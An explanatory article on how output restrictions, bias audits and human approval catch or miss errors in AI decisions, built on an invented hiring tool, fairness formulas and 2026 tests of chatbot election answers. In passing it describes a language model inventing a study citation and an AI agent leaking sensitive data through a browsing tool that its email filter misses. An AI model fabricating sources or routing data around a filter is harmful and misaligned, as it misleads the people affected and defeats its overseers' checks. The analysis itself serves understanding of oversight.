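# Output restrictions, bias audits and human approval: what they catch and miss in AI decisions

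## The three instruments and the decisions they govern

An AI decision is one that an AI system's output makes or shapes, whether the decision is about a person or an action. The output can be a score, a recommendation, text or a step the system takes by operating other software. A credit model makes an AI decision when it rejects a loan application without human review, and so does a judge who reads a computer-generated risk score before setting bail.

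Companies and lawmakers commonly govern such decisions with three instruments. An output restriction is a rule or filter that blocks, alters or labels outputs because of their content or topic. A bias audit compares a system's outputs or errors across groups defined by traits such as sex or race. Human approval requires a person to accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect; much of the literature calls this "human-in-the-loop".

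### An invented employer with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a warehouse company advertises for shift supervisors and receives 1,000 applications. It buys a tool that runs on general-purpose AI, a model (such as a large language model) that attempts any task described to it and usually produces open-ended text. The tool scores and ranks the applicants and writes a short assessment of each. It proposes interviewing the top 200 and rejecting the rest. A recruiter must confirm or change each proposal before any applicant hears from the company.

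The vendor has added an output restriction that bars assessments from mentioning health, religion or pregnancy. If the draft for one applicant mentions that he may need time off for medical treatment, a filter deletes the sentence. The filter works on one text at a time and needs no information about the other 999 applicants or about whether the sentence is true.

A bias audit starts from the whole list. The auditor counts how many men and women, or how many members of each racial group, reached the top 200, and compares the shares. She doesn't need to read any of the assessments to do this.

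With human approval, the recruiter reviews the tool's proposal before the applicant is emailed. She sees one case at a time, with the score, the assessment and the original application, and can check anything in the file she has time for.

All three instruments are in use. Chatbot developers restrict outputs with content filters and refusal rules. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool that has not had a bias audit within the past year. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) names human-in-the-loop oversight and expert evaluation as the two safeguards that dominate AI strategy in policing.

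### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools usually report an impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and the impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Say that 600 men and 400 women applied to the warehouse company, and that the tool's top 200 holds 132 men and 68 women.

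| Group | Applicants | In the top 200 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 132 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 68 | 17% | 0.77 |

The auditor needs a threshold to judge whether 0.77 is a problem. The usual one is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the EEOC (2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally do not treat a rate above that threshold as such evidence. The warehouse company's ratio of 0.77 is below the threshold.

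The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. These exceptions matter for the warehouse company because its result is borderline. Replacing two men in the top 200 with two women would raise the ratio to 0.81, which passes. A standard two-sided significance test on the original counts gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for significance.

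A second version of the ratio applies to tools that score people but leave the selection to someone else. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring group. With the same tool and applicants as before, if 312 of the 600 men and 188 of the 400 women score above the median, the rates are 52% and 47%, and the ratio is 0.90. Counting at the median mostly misses the gap between men and women, which is widest near the top of the ranking.

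The federal basis for the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, as National Law Review points out, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over unequal outcomes. New York City's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio, so the calculation there does not depend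 on the federal text.

### Validity

A perfect impact ratio would not show that a tool ranks applicants well. A tool that ranked the 1,000 applicants by lottery would tend to score close to 1.00 for every large group, but its ranking would lack validity, which is the degree to which an output measures or predicts what its makers say it does. One of the worked examples from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Auditors would calculate its impact ratios the same way whether or not the score had anything to do with fitting in.

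The federal guidelines accept several kinds of evidence for validity. A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with later job performance, for example that supervisors the tool ranked highly run better shifts. Content validity means that the procedure samples important parts of the job, as a test does when it asks candidates to draw up a shift rota. For construct validity, the employer must show that the procedure measures a trait, such as composure under pressure, and that this trait matters for success in the job.

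Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. A ratio of 0.77 is therefore a warning sign, and the employer's main answer to it is evidence of validity. The EEOC text also cautions that evidence good enough to support a pass/fail screen may be too weak to support a ranking. The warehouse company's tool might reliably separate people who have supervised a team from people who never have, but that would not support placing one applicant 200th and another 201st, the difference that decides who gets an interview.

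Criterion evidence is also hard to collect, because the company sees job performance only for the people it hires. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in bail decisions. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it.

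### What a reviewer does with an output

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Overrides are easy to count, but their rate alone doesn't show how much people defer to the AI. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. When judges saw the recommendation, they departed from it in 24.5% of cases and agreed with it in the rest. When they did not see it, their decisions still matched it 70% of the time, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

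It matters more whether the reviewer departs from the advice in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure this, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. The recruiter over-relies if she confirms the rejection of a capable supervisor whom the tool ranked 850th, and under-relies if she strikes off someone it correctly ranked 40th.

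Some researchers use a stricter definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person's own first judgement was correct and they then switched to the AI's wrong advice. A recruiter who would have rejected the capable supervisor anyway over-relied on the tool under the broad definition, but not under the strict one, because her own first judgement was already wrong. The strict definition comes closer to measuring harm that the AI caused, but it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the output. An experiment can collect that record, but an ordinary approval screen usually does not. Because the definitions differ, two studies can report very different rates of over-reliance from similar behaviour.

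Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It is one cause of over-reliance, but the terms are not interchangeable. A recruiter with ninety seconds per file may approve wrong rejections without any special faith in computers. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A survey in which recruiters express healthy scepticism about the tool is therefore weak evidence that they catch its errors.

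### Two baselines for human approval

Whether approval by the recruiter improves decisions depends on the comparison. One baseline is the person working alone, and the other is the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in their review of experiments *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), use separate names for two kinds of success. Human augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy, or just synergy, means that the two together do better than either one alone. With $P$ for performance, $H$ for the human and $A$ for the AI:

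$$\text{augmentation: } P_{HA} > P_H \qquad\qquad \text{synergy: } P_{HA} > \max(P_H, P_A)$$

Synergy implies augmentation, but not the reverse. Suppose a recruiter alone judges 70 of every 100 applicants correctly, the tool alone judges 85 correctly, and the recruiter using the tool judges 78 correctly. The vendor can truthfully advertise an improvement of 8 applicants per 100. Yet the company would have got 7 more right by sending out the tool's proposals unchanged, because the recruiter overturned more good calls than bad ones. If the recruiter alone scored 85 and the tool alone 70, the same combined score of 78 would mean that the tool had made the recruiter less accurate.

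The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to give its recruiters the tool should compare recruiters who use it with recruiters working alone. A lawmaker deciding whether requiring human approval would make an automated process more accurate should compare the tool plus an approver with the tool alone, because the law would add the approver. Researchers often don't measure the tool's performance alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance between two conditions) from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a measurement of the AI working alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but in the smaller set they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. A legislature may also require approval so that someone can answer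 for the decision, which neither baseline measures.

### Epistemic status

Suppose the tool's assessment of the applicant ranked 212th, just below the cut, contains these three sentences: "She has held a forklift licence since 2019. She has a 70% chance of staying in the job for at least a year. A 2021 study by Hallam and Pryce found that supervisors who come from retail adapt slowly to shift work."

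The sentences read equally well. The licence date comes from her application form, where the recruiter can check it in seconds. The 70% is a statistical estimate, which no single file can confirm or refute. The evidence for it is the vendor's test on earlier hires, in which the model's predictions of who would stay a year were wrong 24% of the time. The language model invented the study, including its plausible title and two plausible surnames, and no evidence supports the claim about retail workers.

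These sentences differ in epistemic status, meaning the grounds for taking an output as true, the strength of those grounds, and the uses for which they suffice. Relins and Birks draw a similar contrast between kinds of software. A database query follows fixed rules and returns the same answer to the same input, and someone can verify the answer by tracing the program's logic. A machine learning model trained for one task gives an uncertain estimate. Using it safely depends on knowing the error rate and the direction of the errors, and on whether that rate is acceptable given the consequences of a mistake. They argue that open-ended text usually has no agreed standard of success against which to count errors.

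An output's status depends on how the system produced it and what tests support it, and its wording is a poor guide to either. Even the licence date is only as reliable as the form if ordinary software copied it from there, and if the language model read the form and wrote the sentence itself, it may have picked up the wrong year. The intended use matters just as much. An estimate that is wrong 24% of the time may be good enough for deciding which applicants to telephone first, but much too weak for rejecting the woman at rank 212 without talking to her.

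## What each instrument can detect in principle

### Permitted and true

The vendor's filter would let through all three sentences about the applicant at rank 212, including the one that cites a study nobody wrote. None of them mentions health, religion or pregnancy, so the filter is working as designed. A rule on content divides texts into permitted and forbidden ones. Truth is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

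| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | "She has held a forklift licence since 2019." | "He has never led a team." (His application lists a team of 14.) |
| Forbidden | "He will need time off for surgery in May." | "She is pregnant." (She isn't.) |

The filter deletes the bottom row. That is sensible for this kind of content, because a remark about surgery doesn't belong in a hiring file whether or not it is true. But the filter does not protect the man who led a team of 14.

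The vendor could catch wrong licence dates by adding a check that compares each date with the application form. But this kind of check needs a second record, and most sentences in an assessment have none. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that nobody can formally specify a property such as factual correctness for natural language, so any finite set of rules leaves gaps. McCann writes for a company, Mashin, and is arguing for a different approach, in which software checks every action an AI system requests before carrying it out, but the point about factual correctness doesn't depend on that proposal.

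Filtering a sentence about the surgery out of the language model's output also doesn't undo the surgery's effect on the score. If the model lowered the applicant's score after reading about the surgery in a cover letter, the recruiter sees a low score with no stated reason, and is arguably less able to object than if she had read the sentence.

Harm can also build up from outputs that are each acceptable. Suppose the tool writes "not available on Saturdays" in 30 assessments and lowers each score enough to push the applicant below the cut. The filter passes every note because availability matters for shift work. If 28 of the 30 applicants keep Saturday as a sabbath, the company has turned away nearly everyone who does, without the word "religion" ever appearing. The filter cannot catch this because it checks each assessment separately. The same thing can happen with a sequence of actions.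 McCann describes an AI agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter. The agent queries a database, writes the sensitive result into a web address and opens that address with a browsing tool that the filter doesn't cover.

A filter that examined whole lists and sequences would catch more, but filters also have theoretical limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are some language models for which no efficient filter outside the model can catch all harmful prompts or outputs.

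### A lottery and a perfect tool

A bias audit does use the whole list, but only a few numbers from it. Suppose the warehouse company drops its tool and interviews applicants chosen at random, 120 of the 600 men and 80 of the 400 women. Both selection rates are 20%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but the draw has no validity. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants would make good supervisors, about 60 of the 200 interviews will go to them, the same 30% share as in the pool. The company could do even worse and still pass if it ranked applicants accurately and then interviewed the bottom 20% of the men and the bottom 20% of the women, because the ratio would again be 1.0.

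(The two hats matter. With a single draw from all 1,000 names, chance alone would put one sex or the other below the four-fifths threshold about 9% of the time.)

A tool that makes no mistakes can still fail the four-fifths rule. If it screens 100 men, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 women, of whom 25 are, it selects exactly those 75 people. The selection rates are 50% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. To pass the rule with the same 75 places, the tool would have to select 41 men and 34 women, replacing nine qualified men with nine unqualified women.

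*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022), a paper on bias in hiring, calls the four-fifths rule "agnostic to quality of candidates". The EEOC guidelines encourage employers to use valid selection procedures but do not require a validity study where there is no adverse impact. A company that hires by lottery, with no adverse impact, therefore needs no evidence that its method works, while a company with a perfect tool must produce evidence if the tool has adverse impact. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach, if the whole hiring process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to check or validate its separate parts. A skewed tool can therefore go unexamined if the recruiters who use it favour the groups it disadvantages.

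*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) concludes that the guidelines' emphasis on outcome disparities and the four-fifths rule significantly shapes vendors' practices. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* cites a survey in which the only specific claim vendors of pre-employment tests made publicly was that they met the four-fifths rule.

Many errors leave the counts unchanged. If the tool mixes up two women's files, so that the one who belongs at 40th is ranked 850th and the other takes her place, a capable supervisor loses her interview to someone unsuitable, but the number of women in the top 200 is still 68. The tool might also score long applications higher, even though length is unrelated to how well someone runs a shift. It would then misjudge people in every group, but the ratio wouldn't change if men and women write at similar length.

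What a bias audit detects also depends on which groups it compares. Suppose a tool selects 30 white women, 30 Black men, 10 white men and 10 Black women from a pool with 100 people in each group. Men and women both have a selection rate of 20%, and so do Black and white applicants. Separate audits by sex and by race would each find an impact ratio of 1.0, but an audit of the four combined groups would find a ratio of 0.33 (10% divided by 30%).

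### Where the label "qualified" comes from

The perfect tool requires someone to know who is qualified. In practice, people are labeled qualified based on records, often past managers' ratings or promotions, that may be biased.

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women could do the job, but past managers recorded half of the capable women as unqualified. A tool that reproduces the record exactly will reject those 25 women. An auditor who compares its outputs with the record will find no errors, whichever error measure she uses. Only the impact ratio, which is 0.5, suggests a problem, because it is calculated without the recorded labels.

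This is a good reason to compute impact ratios even though they ignore quality. But a low ratio doesn't prove bias, because the auditor gets 0.5 whether the record is right or wrong. To find out which, she needs evidence independent of the old managers' opinions. For example, the company could score a work sample without names attached, or hire some of the people the tool would have rejected and see how they do.

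Courts have the same difficulty, because tools that assess defendants predict rearrest, a new conviction or a missed court date, and an arrest record shows what the police did as well as what the defendant did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, that historical criminal justice data reflect existing social and institutional biases. If officers arrest people in one district more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict rearrest very well and still overstate how often people from that district commit crimes.

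### Why the fairness measures conflict

An auditor with labels she trusts can compare groups on more than selection rates. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom it rejects. The positive predictive value is the share of selected people who are qualified. If the tool outputs probabilities, she can also check calibration. Among people given a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% should turn out to be qualified, and this should hold for men and women separately.

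Equality on any of these sounds like fair treatment. In general, though, they cannot all be equal at once. Keep the pool in which 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women are qualified, and compare three imperfect tools that give the same results for men and different results for women:

| | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Selection rate | Positive predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
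|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any tool | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Women, tool A | 20 of 25 | 5 of 75 | 25% | 80% | 7% | 20% |
| Women, tool B | 20 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 35% | 57% | 20% | 20% |
| Women, tool C | 20 of 25 | 30 of 75 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Women and men selected by Tool A are equally likely to be qualified, but an unqualified man is three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman. Tool B has equal error rates for women and men. Tool C selects women and men at equal rates but makes the most mistakes. Tool A makes the fewest mistakes but has the worst impact ratio, at 0.5, compared with 0.7 for Tool B and 1.0 for Tool C.

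Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. In a group of $n$ people, the tool selects $bn(1-\text{FNR})$ qualified people and $(1-b)n\,\text{FPR}$ unqualified ones, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The positive predictive value, PPV, fixes the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected at $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Rearranging gives a formula from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

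$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The factor $b/(1-b)$ is 1 for the men and 1/3 for the women. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the women's false positive rate must be a third of the men's, as it is with tool A.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both statements. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the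 formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. This calculation can't establish which side was right about fairness, and the objection about arrest records also applies to the base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that output probabilities. Such a tool can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people also have the same average score in both groups.

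The warehouse numbers show why. Call the average score of the qualified $x$ and that of the unqualified $y$, the same for men and women. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25x + 0.75y = 0.25$$

The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Every qualified person scores 100% and every unqualified person scores 0%, which is perfect prediction.

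When base rates differ, even a perfect tool has unequal selection rates, as the ratio of 0.5 showed. If the tool must have both equal selection rates and equal error rates in this case, the same kind of algebra shows that it has to select qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it no better than the lottery.

Kleinberg and colleagues add that the conditions conflict even when they only have to hold approximately, and that the result applies to human decision-makers as well as software. They decline to recommend one definition over another, so someone has to choose the audit's measure. They should choose it before seeing the results, because a vendor who picks afterwards can often find one that looks good. An auditor at the warehouse company would still struggle to fill in the table because of the selective labels problem.

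### When approval beats the AI alone

A recruiter who reviews each proposal can catch errors that leave group counts unchanged, such as the two swapped files, but she can also introduce new ones. Whether she helps on balance depends on how accurate the tool already is.

Take a yes-or-no task, interview or reject, in which the AI is right with probability $p$. The reviewer overrides wrong outputs at rate $h$ and right outputs at rate $f$. The final decision is correct when the AI was right and she left it alone, or when it was wrong and she overrode it:

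$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-f) + (1-p)h$$

The AI alone has accuracy $p$. Subtracting that leaves $(1-p)h - pf$, the errors she corrects minus the errors she creates. Approval therefore beats the AI alone only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.95$ the right-hand side is 19. Out of 1,000 proposals, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors corrects 25 of them, so she has to overturn fewer than 25 of the 950 correct proposals, or about 2.6%. The requirement tightens quickly as tools improve:

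| Accuracy of the AI alone | $h/f$ must exceed | Most correct outputs a reviewer who catches half the errors may reject |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be correct. A company can test this by having someone re-examine a sample of them, without estimating $h$ or $f$.

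Reviewers can easily fall short of the required ratio. The recruiter who pulled an 85% accurate tool down to 78% could have done so by correcting 6 of its 15 errors in every 100 cases and overturning 13 of its 85 right answers. She would have been quite good at spotting errors, catching 40% of them, but her ratio of $h$ to $f$ would have been 2.6, and she needed 5.7 to keep accuracy at 85%.

A reviewer who ignores the AI and decides for herself has $h$ equal to her accuracy and $f$ equal to her error rate, so she improves on the AI only if she is more accurate. A reviewer who uses the advice selectively can help even when she is less accurate overall, provided she has information the tool lacks. In the framework of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges have case-specific information that never reaches the algorithm, such as signs of remorse. They also respond to noise, such as a defendant's demeanour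 or their own fatigue. The extra information tends to raise $h$, and the noise raises $f$.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates two factors that determine these rates. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. Telling a reviewer to be more sceptical changes her response bias, which raises $h$ and $f$ together.

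Suppose the reviewer's doubt about each output is normally distributed and averages one standard deviation higher for wrong outputs than for right ones. If she overrides the tool whenever her doubt passes the midpoint between the two averages, she catches 69% of the errors but also rejects 31% of the correct outputs, so a tool that was 95% accurate becomes a process that is 69% accurate. With the same ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, she can improve on the tool only by overriding so rarely that she catches fewer than 2% of its errors.

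### What the override condition assumes

In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, but in open-ended work the replacement can also be wrong. A recruiter who strikes out a false sentence in an assessment may write another false one. For such work, $h$ must count only the overrides whose replacement is correct. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, and it applies only if someone can eventually determine which decisions were right.

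It also takes $p$, $h$ and $f$ as fixed. Reviewers may look less closely when errors are rare, so that $h$ falls as $p$ rises. A tool's accuracy can also drop after deployment, for example if the company starts hiring in a country whose qualifications the tool handles badly. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs lowers accuracy from 95% to about 93%, but if the tool's accuracy drops to 80%, she raises it to 86%. Approval can therefore be worth having to protect against such drops, even if it lowers accuracy somewhat in ordinary months. How much it is worth depends on how likely a drop is and how soon anyone would otherwise notice it.

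The most consequential assumption is that all errors cost the same. Let $L$ be the cost of letting a wrong output stand and $M$ the cost of overturning a right one. The condition becomes

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{M}{L}$$

For the warehouse company, the harm from a mistake depends on what the tool proposed. When it proposes a rejection, a missed error means losing a capable supervisor, and a mistaken override means one wasted interview. If losing the supervisor is ten times as bad as wasting an interview, and the tool is right 95% of the time for both kinds of proposal, the required ratio for rejections falls from 19 to 1.9. A recruiter who catches half of the wrong rejections may then overturn up to 26% of the right ones. When the tool proposes an interview, the harms are reversed and the ratio rises to 190. She should therefore be willing to overturn rejections but accept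 nearly all the interview proposals. An approval screen that treats both kinds of proposal alike wastes much of her effort.

Accuracy is an especially poor guide when one outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge would need a ratio above 19 to improve on that model.

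Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone harmless. At 95% accuracy, a cost ratio of 2.6 lowers the bar for overriding a low-risk label to 7.3, and a ratio of 15 lowers it to about 1.3. If only 70% of low-risk labels were right, even a ratio of 2.6 would push the bar below 1, and overriding those labels at random would reduce the expected cost. The problem would then be the tool's cut-off, which a better reviewer would not fix. The estimates are open to dispute because they assign a cost to detaining people who would have done no harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a risk threshold normative rather than empirical, and the same is true of the costs in this formula.

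### Which errors each instrument can reach

A reviewer can catch only what shows up in a single file, so she cannot see that women reach the top 200 at 17% and men at 22%. She will also miss errors she shares with the tool. If she too takes a long application as a sign of diligence, $h$ is close to zero for that mistake however carefully she reads. Such overlap seems common. Berger and colleagues found that people judging without AI advice tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

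The invented study by Hallam and Pryce is even harder to detect because nothing in the file contradicts it. The recruiter has to suspect the citation and look it up. An auditor who counts selections never reads it, and auditing free text has its own difficulties. A validity study can detect an error common to all groups, but none of the three instruments includes one.

| Error | Output restriction | Bias audit | Human approval |
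|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, such as a remark about pregnancy | Yes, if the rule covers the wording; any effect on the score remains | No | Yes, if the reviewer reads the text and knows the rule |
| Group disparity, such as 17% of women and 22% of men selected | No | Yes, for the groups counted and with enough people in each | Not from single files |
| Isolated error, such as a capable applicant ranked 850th | No | No; the counts barely change | Yes, if the file holds evidence against the output |
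| Error common to all groups, such as a bonus for long applications | No | No, as long as selection rates stay similar | Only if the reviewer doesn't share the error |
| Unfounded claim, such as an invented study | Only if it also breaks a content rule | No | Only if the reviewer checks the source |

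## Tests of output restrictions in deployed chatbots

The warehouse company's filter deletes sentences from one kind of document, but a public chatbot takes questions on any subject. Its developer usually combines several restrictions that act at different points between the question and the answer.

### Where each restriction acts

Developers create trained refusals by rewarding a model during training for declining certain requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of Claude, a model the company trains to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. Because these refusals are part of the model itself, they carry over to any product a business builds on it. But they are a learned tendency, so nobody can list in advance exactly which requests the model will decline.

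A classifier is a separate program that estimates whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. It can read the user's message before the model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both together. Describing its next generation of classifiers, Anthropic reports that reading both sides of an exchange more than halved successful attacks by human testers but needed 50% more computing.

Redirection depends on recognising a topic. In 2024 Google had its Gemini chatbot decline election questions and suggest a web search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a milder form, in which Claude answers the question and the Claude.ai website adds a banner that points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's own answers draw on registration rules, deadlines and voting locations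 that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials.

Disclaimers add a warning but don't block any output. Legal bans apply to the company, which must comply through one of the other methods or withdraw the service.

| Restriction | When it acts | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | While the model writes | A refusal or partial answer in the model's own words |
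| Input classifier | Before the model answers | Usually a standard refusal |
| Output classifier | Before or while the answer appears | A blocked or cut-off answer |
| Redirection | Once software recognises the topic | A link or outside data, with or without an answer |
| Disclaimer | In the answer or next to it | The full answer and a warning |
| Legal ban | Before the company offers the service | Whatever the company builds to comply |

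### The October 2026 test of voting answers

Several groups tested chatbots on voting questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned one of these tests from the firm Dewey Digital. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that by late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. They submitted popular searches from Google's autocomplete word for word. The searches covered voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

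The accuracy figures come from a sample of the October answers. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step, so apparently fewer than half of the faulty answers were likely to keep anyone from voting.

Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were faulty, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four would average about 7% faulty answers.

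Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them", which amounts to proposing a topic restriction. Going by the nonprofit's figures, a blanket refusal would block roughly 14 faulty answers in every 100, about 6 of them potentially harmful, but would also withhold 86 with no such fault. Whether that helps voters overall depends on how many then go to their state's election website and how many give up or ask a misinformed friend.

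A content filter would not have caught these errors, because a wrong deadline is on a permitted topic and reads like the right one. Unlike most topics, voting logistics has a reliable second record, which OpenAI draws on by using Democracy Works data. OpenAI announced on October 20 that this feature was live across the United States. The October sample may include ChatGPT answers from before the change. If it does, the rate of one in ten may not describe the chatbot that voters used in the last two weeks of the campaign.

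Checking a chatbot's answers against a second record helps only if that record is accurate. On October 20, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey data. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already picked up its numbers. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the fake pollster had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. A check that compared those answers with the aggregators' pages would have passed them.

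### Two scores for the same model

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They asked 15 ordinary voter questions in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. First they compiled full answers from official sources, and then seven analysts graded the models' answers against them. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%.

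Anthropic had published a very different figure for Sonnet 4.6 in April. The company tested the model with 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. The model responded appropriately 99.8% of the time, or all but once in 600 requests.

Both figures can be right, because Anthropic checked whether the model helped with the requests it should help with and declined the others, while De la Fuente and colleagues checked whether the help was correct and complete. A model that answers a legitimate question with the previous election's deadline could pass the first test but would fail the second. The 99.8% therefore does not measure how reliable Claude's voting information was.

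Anthropic also measured how often its models searched the web when asked about the midterms, which is closer to a measure of accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. But de la Fuente and colleagues also ran their test with web search enabled, and 36% of Sonnet's English answers still fell short.

The models did well in another part of the test, which had five leading questions for each state based on recurring false or misleading claims, for example about noncitizen voting or tampering with voter rolls. No model affirmed such claims more than 4% of the time. Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers in 18% and 22% of cases, but all six models usually refuted the claim. A language model graded the answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample. Models can recognise a well-known false claim from the question itself, but not a state's recent change to its voter ID rules, which probably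 explains much of the difference.

The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. These numbers can't be averaged into one error rate because the groups asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

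### Harmful answers let through

Restrictions have worked much better when the text itself shows that the content is forbidden. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a classifier can learn to recognise them without knowing anything about the user. The hiring filter can likewise recognise most remarks about pregnancy from their wording.

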